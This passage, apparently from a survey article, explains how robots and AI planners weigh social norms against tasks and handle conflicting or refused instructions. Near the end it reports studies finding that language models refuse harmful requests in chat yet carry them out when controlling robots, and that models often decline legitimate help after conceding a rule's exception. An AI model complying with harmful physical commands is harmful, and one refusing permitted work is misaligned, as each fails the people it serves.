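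NormAct leaves more room for a trade-off because it has no stated penalty. The large effect of a plain scene description suggests that models often overlook norms, but even when given the rule, they broke it in 36.2% of trials. They may have put the errand first in some of these trials and made ordinary planning mistakes in others.

To tell them apart, a benchmark could state the rule and vary how long it takes to follow, for example by putting two people in the line in some scenes and 20 in others. A planner that waits behind two people but pushes past 20 is trading the norm against time, like a robot trained with too small a penalty. One that pushes in equally often in both cases probably has some other problem. Neither benchmark systematically varies the time needed to follow the rule.

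A robot that overlooks the line needs better perception or a reminder, while one that sees the line but gives its errand priority needs a different way of choosing between them. The mix of these two failures may have changed since these tests, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released more capable models than those tested. A model that notices more norms overlooks fewer of them, so deliberate trade-offs could make up a larger share of the remaining violations.

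### Courtesy and pace in robotaxis

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has had to make this trade-off on public roads. For years, its cars in San Francisco were unusually polite. If one reached a stop sign at the same time as another driver, it would wait for the other to go. Bindley (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said that the company needed the change to expand in such a busy city and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic.

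Ludwick's argument is about the group's time as well as the car's. Suppose a robotaxi with six cars behind it waits five seconds to let one driver in. The seven cars lose 35 seconds in total, which may be more than that driver gains. Politeness on a busy street can therefore shift waiting onto other people, as the robot's rudeness did at the parcel counter.

The people Bindley interviewed described benefits and drawbacks of the change. One frequent passenger had avoided taking Waymos downtown, and had once been stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked vehicle. She now found that the cars handled downtown traffic as well as a human driver. However, a pedestrian was startled when a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front. Police in nearby San Bruno also stopped one for an illegal U-turn.

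These accounts can't show how much time the cars gained or how often they drove less considerately. Waymo says its cars have 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers. That figure doesn't compare the cars before and after the change, and it leaves out incidents that frighten a pedestrian without injuring them.

A later incident shows how much a company can lose over time when its cars fail to wait. On November 6, 2026, the California Highway Patrol held back traffic on a freeway near San Francisco while officers cleared debris. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* reports that a Waymo edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitated. Officers closed the gap, and the car returned to the stopped lane.

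The same month, California regulators banned Waymo from the state's freeways. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the regulators cited a string of incidents, including an attempt to pass a rolling police roadblock. Waymo then suspended interstate driving nationwide and recalled its cars for a software update.

Neither report links the incident to the more assertive programming. The recall concerned closed freeway lanes and intersections where people direct traffic by hand, so the cause may have been a failure to recognise the roadblock rather than a decision rule that ignored it. Either way, a fleet that has to stay off freeways loses far more time than one car could have saved by getting past the police.

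## Choosing between a norm and the task

A robot that knows a norm and sees that it applies still has to decide what to do about its task. A norm-goal conflict arises when the best way, or every way, to reach the goal breaks a norm. At the parcel counter, the robot can comply and still collect the parcel, so it only has to decide how much delay to accept. Kollingbaum and colleagues' research institute had no such option, because every way of analysing its data broke the contract. An agent in that position has to break the norm, give up the goal, or get someone to change the task or the norm.

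Uncertainty makes these cases harder to tell apart. A robot that sets off down a hospital corridor can only estimate how likely it is to have to squeeze past a patient. If every route carries some risk of this, the robot can't be sure of complying with the norm on any of them, even though one route may be far safer than another.

### Obligations before desires

One way to settle such conflicts is to fix the order of priority in advance. Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001), in *The BOID Architecture*, do this for an agent's beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, which give the design its name. Each component consists of rules of the form "if a, then w". The agent builds up a set of statements about what it will try to bring about:

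1. It starts with its observations.
2. It finds the rules that apply. A rule applies if the set contains a and does not contain the opposite of w.
3. It uses the applicable rule with the highest priority and adds w to the set.
4. It repeats this until no rule adds anything new.

Beliefs have the highest priority, so the agent works out the consequences of each new statement before it turns to the next obligation or desire.

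Suppose the parcel robot observes that others are waiting. It has an obligation to wait its turn if others are waiting, a desire to go first, and the belief that it can't do both. If obligations come before desires, it adds "wait my turn" to the set, then adds "not go first" because of its belief. The desire no longer applies, because the set contains its opposite. If desires come first, the robot adds "go first", and the obligation no longer applies for the same reason.

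Four components can be ordered in 24 ways. Broersen and colleagues consider only the six orders that start with beliefs, since an agent whose desires override its beliefs is prone to wishful thinking. They call the agent "social" in the three orders that put obligations before desires, and "selfish" in the other three. In one of their examples, an agent intends to go to a conference, is obliged not to spend too much on it, and wants a good hotel. Its secretary has already booked an expensive flight. The social agent ends up in a cheap hotel and the selfish agent in a better one.

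Whether the robot pushes in depends largely on whether the designer classifies its errand as a desire or an intention, which in this design is something the agent has already decided to do. Some social agents put intentions before obligations to keep their behaviour stable. Broersen and colleagues give the example of someone who intends to go to the cinema but is obliged to visit their mother, and who goes to the cinema unless they reconsider. Similarly, a robot of this kind that has already decided to go first will push in, even though its obligations outrank its desires.

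The order also does not vary with the length of the wait or the urgency of the task. A robot that puts obligations first will wait behind three hundred people just as it would behind three, even if it is collecting a bag of blood rather than a magazine.

### Rulebooks for self-driving cars

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, rank individual rules instead of whole components, and they don't require a complete ranking. They developed the method for the self-driving cars of the company nuTonomy. A rule r gives every possible course of events x a number r(x), which is 0 if x complies and larger the worse the violation. A rulebook is a set of such rules with priorities between some or all of them. One course of events x is at least as good as another, y, if

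for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a rule r′ of higher priority with r′(x) < r′(y).

So x may do worse than y on one rule only if it does better on a more important one.

Measuring the degree of violation matters most when no option complies. If a speed-limit rule only records whether a car ever exceeded 45 km/h, then once the car has had to exceed that speed, slowing down again does not reduce the violation. Censi and colleagues suggest counting the time spent above the limit instead. A queueing rule could likewise count how many people the robot passes. Even when every option breaks a rule, the method looks for the least bad one.

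Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, one of its designers, contrasts this with planners that divide requirements into "hard" and "soft" constraints. In Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal*, she points out that such a planner has no guidance when it can't satisfy a hard constraint, even though the car still has to do something.

In an example from Censi and colleagues, an obstacle partly blocks a car's lane. The table shows four possible paths, with 1 for a violation and 0 for compliance.

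| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second longest |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

No path complies with every rule. The rulebook gives the highest priority to not being blocked and the lowest to length, which makes path a the worst. Getting past the obstacle is the car's task, so the task here outranks both lane-keeping and clearance. Path c is better than path d because it is shorter and otherwise equal. But paths b and c can't be compared, because the rulebook doesn't rank lane-keeping against clearance. The order from best to worst is b, c, d, a if lane-keeping comes first, and c, d, b, a if clearance does.

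A car can only drive one path, so its developers have to decide how to rank any rules whose order has been left open before it goes on the road. Slutsky regards these gaps as an advantage. According to Iowa State University, he suggests that the law could give top priority to avoiding harm to people and property, and let manufacturers decide whether staying in lane matters more than staying away from the kerb.

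The right ranking can also vary with the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving cars, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, which may put progress above the rules of the road and drive against traffic. The benchmark includes a procedure that adjusts a default ranking by swapping the priorities of groups of rules, to bring the ranking closer to people's judgments of sample paths.

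A complete ranking produces a lexicographic order, like that of a dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words with the same first letter. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) explains that weighted scores correspond to the opposite case, in which all rules are equally important. In a lexicographic order, if the top rule uses a fine scale, such as clearance measured to the millimetre, two paths almost never tie on it, so the rules below it almost never count. Censi and colleagues' clearance rule avoids this problem by counting only whether the car comes closer than a set minimum. Many paths then tie at zero and the lower rules can decide between them, but somebody has to choose the minimum.

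### Weighted norms in temporal logic

With a ranking, no number of minor violations can outweigh one violation of a more important norm. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, allow this by giving each norm a weight. They write the norms in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic:

- G p: p is true now and at every later step.
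- F p: p is true now or at some later step.
- X p: p is true at the next step.
- p U q: p is true until q is true.

A norm is a pair ⟨w, φ⟩ of a weight and a formula. The test case is a simulated robot vacuum cleaner in a two-room home with one human occupant. The robot has up to four norms, shown here with simplified formulas.

| Norm | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | G roomsClean | 1 |
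| Do not get damaged | G ¬robotDamaged | 200 |
| Do not let people get injured | G ¬personInjured | 40,000 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | G (¬robotTalks U ¬personTalks) | 5 |

Cleaning is the robot's task, so the task is itself a norm, and the one with the lowest weight.

If the robot can't obey all its norms, it may suspend some of them for a while, but it pays the norm's weight for every step of suspension. The total violation cost is

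Viol = Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ wᵢ sᵢ(t)

where sᵢ(t) is 1 if the robot suspends norm i at step t and 0 if it doesn't. The discount factor γ is 0.99, so each step counts 1% less than the one before. Without discounting, every norm that the robot breaks for ever would have an infinite cost, and the robot couldn't compare them.

To plan, the software turns each formula into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks whether events so far are on course to satisfy the formula. It combines these automata with the Markov decision process that describes the home. At each step, the robot chooses a physical action and whether to keep or suspend each norm. The software estimates the lowest expected cost from every state and improves these estimates until they settle. The robot then takes the action with the lowest expected cost.

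Kasenberg and Scheutz tested four scenarios. In the simplest, the robot has only the cleaning norm, which it can't satisfy all the time because the person keeps making messes and its battery runs down. It stops to recharge now and then, because a flat battery would leave it unable to clean ever again. The other three scenarios each involve a hazard on the floor:

| Hazard | Option | Violation cost |
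|---|---|---|
| A puddle that would damage the robot and dries up in three steps | Wait for it to dry | 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² = 2.97 |
| | Vacuum it now | 200 |
| Broken glass; the robot can't warn the person | Leave it for even one step | At least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001 |
| | Vacuum it now | 200 |
| Broken glass; the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone | Interrupt, then leave the glass | 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1/(1 − 0.99) = 103.96 |
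| | Vacuum it now | 200 |

At any given step, there is a 0.125 chance that the person enters the room where the glass is. The chance that the call is still going on when the robot arrives is 0.8. The robot waits for the puddle to dry, cleaning the other room in the meantime if necessary. If it can't give a warning, it removes the glass and damages itself in doing so. Otherwise, it interrupts the call to give the warning and then leaves the glass on the floor permanently.

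That last choice depends on the discount factor as well as the weights. The penalty for a floor that stays dirty forever is 100 with γ = 0.99 but 200 with γ = 0.995. Warning the person and leaving the glass would then carry a penalty of 203.98, so the robot would vacuum up the glass instead. Kasenberg and Scheutz accept that it is debatable whether later violations should count less. Their evidence that the weights work is also fairly limited. Kasenberg (2018) reports in *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains* that behaviour in every simulated test matched the researchers' intuitions, but the researchers had chosen the weights themselves.

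Planning also becomes much harder with each added norm. With four norms, the robot has 16 combinations of norms kept and suspended to consider at each step, and with 20, which a hospital lobby could easily have, it has more than a million.

### Learning the weights from demonstrations

Designers could avoid choosing the weights by having the robot infer them from someone's behaviour. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, assume that the robot knows the possible norms and watches a demonstrator who follows them as well as possible. The method looks for weights that would make an agent behave like the demonstrator:

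1. For each state, record which actions the demonstrator took. Treat these as equally acceptable and all others as unacceptable.
2. Guess a set of weights that add up to 1, and calculate the violation cost of each action.
3. Turn the costs into probabilities, with each action's probability proportional to exp(−β × cost). The larger β is, the more strongly this favours the cheapest action.
4. Measure the mismatch between these probabilities, Q, and the demonstrator's, P, by their relative entropy, Σ P log(P/Q).
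5. Adjust the weights a little in the direction that reduces the mismatch, and repeat from step 3 with new costs.

They tested this on a three-by-three grid. An agent starts in the bottom-left corner and has one norm to be in the top-left cell and another to stay out of the cell between them. If the second norm's weight is less than about 1.82 times the first's, the agent goes straight through the forbidden cell. Between 1.82 and 9.5 times, it goes around through the centre, and between 9.5 and 14 times, it takes the longer route along the right-hand side. Above 14 times, it gives up on reaching the top-left cell. Even on a detour, the agent may enter the forbidden cell by accident, because each move has a 20% chance of going in the wrong direction.

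| Demonstrator's route | Actual weights (good cell, bad cell) | Learned weights (good cell, bad cell) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight through | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.668, 0.332 |
| Through the centre | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.324, 0.673 |
| Along the right-hand side | 0.08, 0.92 | 0.082, 0.898 |
| Avoids the bad cell and ignores the good one | 0.06, 0.94 | 0, 0.934 |

The learner also considered two misleading norms, the opposites of the real ones, and gave them little or no weight. It reproduced the demonstrator's policy exactly in the first three cases but got some states wrong in the last.

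The learned weights can still be far from the true ones. In the first case, the demonstrator cared equally about both norms, but the learner gave one twice the weight of the other. Both sets of weights lead to the same route, so they couldn't be distinguished from the demonstrations. More varied demonstrations would help. The method also treats the demonstrator's behaviour as correct, so a robot that watched people push in would learn a low weight for the queue.

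### Supervisors for learning agents

Both planners in the previous sections need a model of what each action will lead to, which a reinforcement-learning agent often lacks. *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) adds a normative supervisor to such an agent. The supervisor translates the agent's situation and norms into a deontic logic that allows for exceptions. A theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from logical statements, then determines which actions comply.

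The supervisor can work in two ways. In online compliance checking, it removes forbidden actions from the agent's options at each step, and if no action complies, it offers a "lesser evil". In norm-guided reinforcement learning, the supervisor evaluates the agent's actions during training, and the agent learns to avoid violations as a second objective alongside its task. Neufeld tested both methods on simple computer games and found that both were effective but flawed, and that they worked best together.

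Alcaraz explains that checking actions one by one isn't enough, because an action that is allowed now may lead to a situation in which every option breaks a norm. For example, a hospital robot may be allowed to enter a narrow corridor but then be able to leave only by pushing past a patient. The agent can't tell which forbidden action would cause the fewest violations later, because it learned only about its task.

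Norm-guided learning addresses this with two estimates for each action a in state s. Q_R(s, a) is the total task reward the agent expects if it takes the action, and Q_V(s, a) is minus the number of norm violations it expects. An action likely to lead to a violation ten steps later therefore has a low Q_V.

Alcaraz's π-NoCCHIO uses the same two estimates with a different supervisor. Software models of several stakeholders, such as a taxi company and the police, supply arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation. If the norm applies and the agent has broken it, the agent receives a signal of −1. An operator can also switch some norms on or off by hand. The agent can run without the stakeholder models after training, so the company can remove them and keep its internal rules private.

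To choose an action, the agent uses strict lexicographic selection. It keeps only the actions with the highest Q_V and then takes the one with the highest Q_R. In one of Alcaraz's examples, a taxi approaches a customer on a road with a limit of 50 km/h and a parking spot nearby:

| Action | Q_R | Q_V |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | −1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
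| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 |

The two actions with a Q_V of 0 remain, and the taxi drives to the parking spot at 50 km/h. It would do so however large the reward for stopping on the road.

Strict selection can reject a good action because of a tiny difference in Q_V, which may only be an error in an estimate that the agent is still learning. Alcaraz therefore proposes δ-lexicographic selection, where δ is a tolerance. The agent keeps every action that satisfies

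Q_V(s, a) ≥ max Q_V − δ

and then takes the one with the highest Q_R, with no tolerance at this last stage. If δ is 0, this is the same as strict selection. Neufeld's version has an absolute threshold instead. The agent keeps all actions whose Q_V is at least a fixed number, and if there are none, it keeps those with the highest Q_V.

Alcaraz tested both forms of selection in a simulated town of 10 by 10 squares. A taxi has to pick up a passenger and deliver them to a building without driving on the pavement, speeding, or stopping on the road. One passenger stands on the road and another at a parking spot, where the taxi loses 5 points for the pickup. The taxi trained for two million steps.

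- In the basic version, it scored 77 points without a violation, out of a possible 79. It lost the other two because it couldn't tell exactly when a change in the time of day would alter the rules.
- In a version with no penalty for time spent without a passenger, it reached the maximum of 140.5, partly by waiting until an exception allowed it to speed.
- In another version, a simulated operator sometimes enforced the speed limit despite the exception, and the taxi obeyed.
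- In the last version, the taxi could take a shortcut across a square of pavement. With strict selection it kept to the road. (Alcaraz writes that it "stayed on the pavement", which must be a slip.) With δ = 1 it took the shortcut, earning more reward at the cost of one violation.

These results show that an agent can learn from two separate estimates and that the tolerance has the intended effect. Alcaraz didn't test an agent that used weights, so it's unclear whether this approach works better. In the first two versions, the taxi could deliver its passenger without breaking a norm, and in the last version, the shortcut only improved its score. The tests therefore provide little evidence of what the agent does when it can't complete its task without breaking a norm.

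Discounting may make strict selection behave oddly when a violation is unavoidable. Alcaraz advises counting future violations in full if the task has a fixed end, but the experiments used a discount factor of 0.99. A violation ten steps away then counts as only 0.90 of a violation now. A strict agent would therefore put off the violation for as long as possible, however much the delay harmed its task.

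### Three routes to a ward

To compare the methods, suppose a hospital robot has to take a parcel to a ward without cutting across people in a queue. Route A goes through a crowded waiting room, route B along a side corridor, and route C round by a service lift. The robot can break the norm at most once per trip, so the probability of a violation equals the expected number of violations.

| Route | Time | Chance of a violation |
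|---|---|---|
| A | 20 seconds | 0.30 |
| B | 35 seconds | 0.02 |
| C | 120 seconds | 0.01 |

With weights, the robot minimises time + w × chance, where w is the number of seconds it is willing to spend to avoid one violation. It is indifferent between A and B if

20 + 0.30w = 35 + 0.02w

which gives w = 15/0.28, or about 54. It is indifferent between B and C if 35 + 0.02w = 120 + 0.01w, which gives w = 8,500.

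With two separate estimates, Q_V is −0.30 for A, −0.02 for B and −0.01 for C. Under strict selection, the robot takes C. With a tolerance δ, it keeps every route whose Q_V is at least −0.01 − δ. Route B qualifies once δ reaches 0.01, and A once δ reaches 0.29. The robot then takes the fastest route that qualifies.

| Method | Setting | Route |
|---|---|---|
| BOID | Desires first | A |
| BOID | Obligations first, with any risk above 5% counting as a breach | B |
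| Rulebook | Risk ranks above time | C |
| Rulebook | Risk and time unranked | Any of the three |
| Weights | w below 54 | A |
| Weights | w between 54 and 8,500 | B |
| Weights | w above 8,500 | C |
| Online compliance checking | None | Sets off on A |
| Strict lexicographic selection | None | C |
| δ-lexicographic selection | δ below 0.01 | C |
| δ-lexicographic selection | δ from 0.01 to just under 0.29 | B |
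| δ-lexicographic selection | δ of 0.29 or more | A |

BOID needs the 5% limit because its rules have no probabilities. If any risk counted as a breach, a robot that put obligations first would have no acceptable route. Online compliance checking lets the robot start on route A because entering a waiting room breaks no norm. It intervenes only when the robot is about to cut across the queue.

**Rigidity.** Under strict priority, the robot spends 85 extra seconds on route C to reduce the risk of a violation from 2% to 1%. That is 8,500 seconds, or more than two hours, for each violation prevented on average. The difference in risk might not be real, since a standard statistical test would need about 2,300 trips on each route to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. If the robot could also stay in the storeroom, where it can't break the norm, strict priority would keep it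 there. A designer could prevent this by making delivery an obligation too, but would then have to rank it against the queueing norm.

**Arbitrary weights.** Nobody can measure how many seconds of delay a robot should accept to avoid cutting across a queue. In this example, though, every weight from 54 to 8,500 leads to B, so two designers whose weights differ by a factor of 100 could still agree on the route.

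But the same wide range makes the weight hard to learn. Someone who always takes B reveals only that their weight is somewhere in that range. Suppose the hospital then opens a fourth route that takes 60 seconds and carries no risk. It is better than B only for weights above 1,250, and the earlier demonstrations can't show whether the person's weight is above or below that figure.

A weight, like the penalty on the parcel robot, lets urgency override the norm. If the parcel is urgent and each second counts ten times as much, the robot switches from A to B only at a weight of about 536. A robot with a weight of 500 would therefore take B on ordinary trips and A on urgent ones. This may be right when the parcel is a bag of blood, but a user could exploit it by marking every parcel urgent. With a δ of 0.05, the robot takes B whether or not the parcel is urgent.

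That protection depends on the tolerance δ. A tolerance of 1, as in Alcaraz's taxi test, would allow all three routes here, and the robot would take A.

The robot's choice also depends on whether the limit is relative or absolute. Suppose that at visiting time the chance of a violation rises by 0.10 on every route. With a relative limit δ of 0.04, the robot still takes B, because B is only slightly riskier than C. With an absolute limit of 0.05, no route qualifies, and the robot falls back on C. The relative limit keeps the robot quick but lets it accept a 12% chance of a violation without the warning that an absolute limit would give when conditions worsen.

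Alcaraz also suggests setting the tolerance as a percentage of the gap between the best and worst options. At 10%, the tolerance in the original example is 0.029 and the robot takes B. If a fourth route with three expected violations is added, the gap grows to 2.99 and the tolerance to 0.299. A now qualifies and the robot takes it, accepting a 30% risk instead of a 2% one because of a route it would never choose.

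The effects of even a sensible tolerance add up over many trips. If the robot makes 100 trips a day, taking B instead of C saves 8,500 seconds and causes one extra violation a day on average. The hospital gains the time, but the violation affects the people in the queue. π-NoCCHIO uses arguments from its stakeholder models only to determine whether a norm applies, and the designer sets the tolerance, δ. A procedure like the one in ScenicRules could base the tolerance on people's judgments instead, but the result would depend on whether the hospital asked its managers or its patients.

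## Exceptions, clashing norms and refused instructions

Weights and lexicographic selection both require a list of norms whose importance is already settled, but in ordinary life the list keeps changing. Suppose a woman tells her household robot not to help her cook, then weeks later asks it to help with some vegetables. A robot designed to rank prohibitions above obligations would refuse. One designed to rank obligations higher would help, but it would also keep helping after she told it to stop. Neither fixed order works in both cases, because the right response depends on what she said last and how much of her earlier wish she meant to withdraw.

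### When obeying one norm breaks another

In a norm-norm conflict, obeying one norm breaks another. Santos, Zahn and colleagues, in *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*, call a conflict direct if the two norms concern the same act, such as an obligation to help and a prohibition on helping. A program can find direct conflicts by comparing the norms. To find an indirect conflict, it also needs to know how acts are related, for example that frying onions is a way of cooking. Two obligations also conflict if nobody could fulfil both at once.

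A permission and a prohibition clash less severely, because an agent can satisfy both by not using the permission. But a robot that always did this could never act on an exception.

Designers have borrowed three principles from law for settling conflicts:

- **The later norm prevails.** This makes sense only if both norms come from the same authority. A visitor can't cancel a hospital's rule just by speaking after the hospital did.
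- **The more specific norm prevails.** In one example, a rule forbids eating with the fingers, and another permits it for asparagus. The asparagus eater may use their fingers but still has to put a napkin on their lap.
- **The norm from the higher authority prevails.** This requires an agreed order of authorities.

Other methods rewrite the norms. If an agent is forbidden to deploy X when 5 ≤ X < 10 and obliged to deploy it when 8 < X < 10, narrowing the prohibition to 5 ≤ X ≤ 8 removes the overlap. But someone has to keep track of every edit, in case the person who caused it changes their mind.

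### "Do not help me cook"

The cooking example comes from *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024). The paper's Defeasible Deontic Inheritance Calculus stores each of a person's statements unedited, along with its time, and infers from all of them what the person now wants. "Defeasible" means that a later statement can overturn a conclusion.

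The calculus relies on the way norms pass between general and specific acts. Write b → a if doing b always involves doing a, as helping to cook vegetables involves helping to cook. Then:

- F a gives F b. A ban on helping to cook also bans helping with vegetables, fish or soup.
- O b gives O a. Someone who must wear a helmet must wear head protection.

Each inference holds only by default. The inference from F a to F b fails if the person has since contradicted it in a statement about b itself, about a more specific act, or about an act between b and a.

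A robot hears a user say "do not help me cook" and concludes that every form of helping is forbidden. Weeks later the user says "help me cook these vegetables". The new obligation implies that helping with the vegetables is not forbidden, which blocks the earlier inference for that act. Nothing the user said blocks the inference for fish, so helping with fish remains forbidden.

| Act | After the first statement | After both | After both, in the opposite order |
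|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with these vegetables | Forbidden | Required | Forbidden |
| Helping with the fish | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Helping in some way | Forbidden | Required | Forbidden |

The last row changes to "required" because helping with the vegetables is a way of helping. If the order is reversed, the general ban comes last and cancels the request completely.

Olson and colleagues call the principle that the specific norm prevails a red herring. For example, "you must cook" and "you cannot cook vegetables" don't conflict, because one can obey both by cooking something else. The specific norm therefore only seems to prevail, whichever comes first. When two statements do conflict, the calculus follows the later one.

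Letting the later instruction prevail can be dangerous. Suppose a user tells the robot "wake me if the fire alarm goes off" and, a week later, "do not disturb me". Waking the user would disturb them, so the later instruction overrides the earlier one and the robot lets them sleep through the alarm. Most people would assume that the exception for fire still applied. A rule that the more specific norm prevails would preserve the exception, as would a ranking that put safety first. A robot therefore needs to consider how important instructions are as well as the order in which they were given.

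### A test with 1,536 dialogues

*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) describes a successor to the calculus that runs in SocialBot, a dialogue system. SocialBot learns what people like and whom it may tell. Before it answers a question about someone, it checks whether that person's statements permit the answer.

The new version adds a default for when the person has said nothing. SocialBot treats sharing as forbidden until someone permits it, which suits private information. Olson and colleagues suggest allowing harmless acts, such as walking or sitting, unless someone forbids them. They also treat obligations as permissions. If a user named Karli says that the system must share her health conditions with her children, it may do so when the subject comes up, but it won't seek the children out to tell them. A robot built this way would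 be allowed to help with the vegetables but would have no reason to start.

The researchers generated 1,536 short dialogues covering every combination of conflict type, preference and statement in their scheme. In one, Plato likes juice and soda. He tells SocialBot not to share his preferences about drinks with Socrates, then says it may share his preferences about juice. Socrates asks what Plato likes, and SocialBot declines to say. The ban covers all drinks but applies only to Socrates, while the permission covers only juice but applies to any listener. When two norms overlap in this way, the system follows the ban, regardless of which Plato stated first.

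SocialBot gave the expected answer in all 1,536 cases, which is good evidence that the program turns simple English sentences into norms and applies its rules without mistakes. Because the researchers wrote the expected answers themselves, the result doesn't show whether the rules match what people mean. Many listeners would take Plato's second remark as an exception to his first, and would tell Socrates about the juice. With private information, it's probably better to err toward the cautious reading, since Plato can repeat his permission but can't undo a disclosure.

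The dialogues also involved only one kind of act, and people phrase their wishes in far more varied ways. Olson and colleagues are collecting conversations with real users, which would test this directly.

Neither version can combine the wishes of several people. If the woman wants help in the kitchen and her mother wants the robot kept out, the order in which they spoke does not resolve the conflict. Santos and colleagues describe a method that draws each norm as a point and each conflict as a line between two points. The agent first applies any ranking it has of the people or groups behind the norms. One way to resolve the remaining conflicts is to keep the largest set of norms with no lines between them. This maximises the number of norms obeyed regardless of their importance, so a single fire-safety rule that clashed with three rules of etiquette would be dropped.

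### Accepting and refusing instructions

Many of a robot's tasks are themselves instructions, so a person who asks for something forbidden sets the duty to obey against another norm. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, list what a robot should establish before it accepts an instruction:

1. Does it know how to do this?
2. Is it physically able to?
3. Can it do it now, given its other goals?
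4. Does its social role oblige it to do this for this person?
5. Would doing it break a norm?

The first three conditions are uncontroversial. Briggs, Williams and colleagues defend the other two in *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* with examples of robots that don't check them. One robot follows a stranger down the street because the stranger told it to. Another tears a plank off the neighbour's fence because a builder asked for one more.

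Briggs and Scheutz added these checks to DIARC, the architecture behind the kitchen robot with the knife. Its central rule is

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

A robot adopts an outcome as a goal if it is obliged to achieve that outcome and has no permission not to. When there is danger, the robot has that permission, so it no longer has a duty to obey.

In a demonstration, a person told a Nao robot at the edge of a surface to walk forward. Its sonar found nothing ahead to stand on, so it refused. When the person repeated the order, the robot already believed that there was no support, so it didn't adopt the goal and replied that walking was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it. The robot's rule about edges allows exceptions, and the promise counted as one, so the robot walked at the next command. As in the cooking example, new information changed the conclusion without deleting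 the rule. But the robot simply believed the promise, and anyone who wanted to damage the robot could have said the same thing.

Refusals can influence people. In experiments that Briggs and colleagues review, participants told a Nao robot to knock down towers of cans, including a red one it had apparently just built. The robot protested and complied only after repeated orders. Between a third and a half of participants ended the task before the robot had made all its protests. A hidden operator controlled the robot, so the experiments tested people's reactions, not a robot's judgment.

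The wording of a refusal also affects how people judge the robot. In another experiment, 58 people watched videos in which a player asked a robot either to give a hint in a board game or to look for money in an absent opponent's wallet. The robot replied with a mild question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me…?") or a rebuke. Viewers found the rebuke much too harsh for the hint request and liked the robot less for it. They found the question slightly too mild for the wallet request, though the evidence for this was weaker. *When Robots Say No*, a benchmark for refusing unsafe commands, also includes constructive refusals, which propose a safer alternative.

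Language models can refuse harmful requests in chat and still carry them out when they control a robot, so testing refusals in chat is a poor guide to how a model will behave with a robot arm. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports that models refused 73% of harmful requests in text when a user made them, and 84% when the text described a robot's task. When the models controlled a simulated robot, they refused only 18% to 25%, depending on the method of control. Six models tested with a physical robot refused in 18% of 612 trials. Two of them, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol, never refused in their 201 physical trials, though in text GPT-6 Sol had refused 76% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol had refused them all.

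Language models also refuse when they should help. Pattison (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, asked 18 model configurations for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd, illegitimate or open to a justified exception. In 57.5% of cases, the models engaged with the reason against the rule but still declined to help. A robot that behaved this way would acknowledge that an ambulance crew had a good reason to skip the queue, but still make the crew wait.

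A robot controller that violates safety requirements less often need not refuse more harmless instructions. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models as controllers of a care robot and found no significant correlation between how often a model violated safety requirements and how often it refused harmless instructions (ρ = −0.099).

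### Questions that imply consent

A robot given an ambiguous instruction normally asks what the person meant, for example which of two cups to bring. Many systems ask before they check whether the act is permissible. But people usually ask for details only if they might act on the answer, so the question suggests that the robot is willing to carry out the instruction.

Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, tested the effect of such questions on 58 people who watched videos online. The first video presented two computers as laboratory equipment, one of them running an experiment. In the second, half the viewers saw a man tell a robot to knock over "the computer", and the robot asked whether he meant the left or the right one. The other half saw the same exchange with "inspect" instead of "knock over".

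Viewers rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over a computer, both before and after the second video. Ratings rose by about one standard deviation more among those who saw the "knock over" exchange than among the "inspect" group (95% credible interval 0.49 to 1.60). Their estimates of what the robot itself considered permissible shifted by a similar amount.

The robot's question may not have caused all of this. Only one group heard a person ask for a computer to be knocked over, and Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the request alone could have made the act seem more acceptable.

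Their later experiment removes the problem. Jackson and Williams (2022), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, changed DIARC so that it simulates every reading of an ambiguous command before it replies. It then counts the readings that are both feasible and permissible:

- If there are none, the robot explains why it can't carry out any of them.
- If there is one, it says that it assumes this is what the person meant, and begins.
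- If there are several, it asks the person to choose among those only.

When someone tells the robot to "get the vase" and it isn't allowed to touch the fragile vase, it fetches the plastic one and explains why. If there are two notebooks and someone tells it to destroy "the notebook", it refuses to destroy either.

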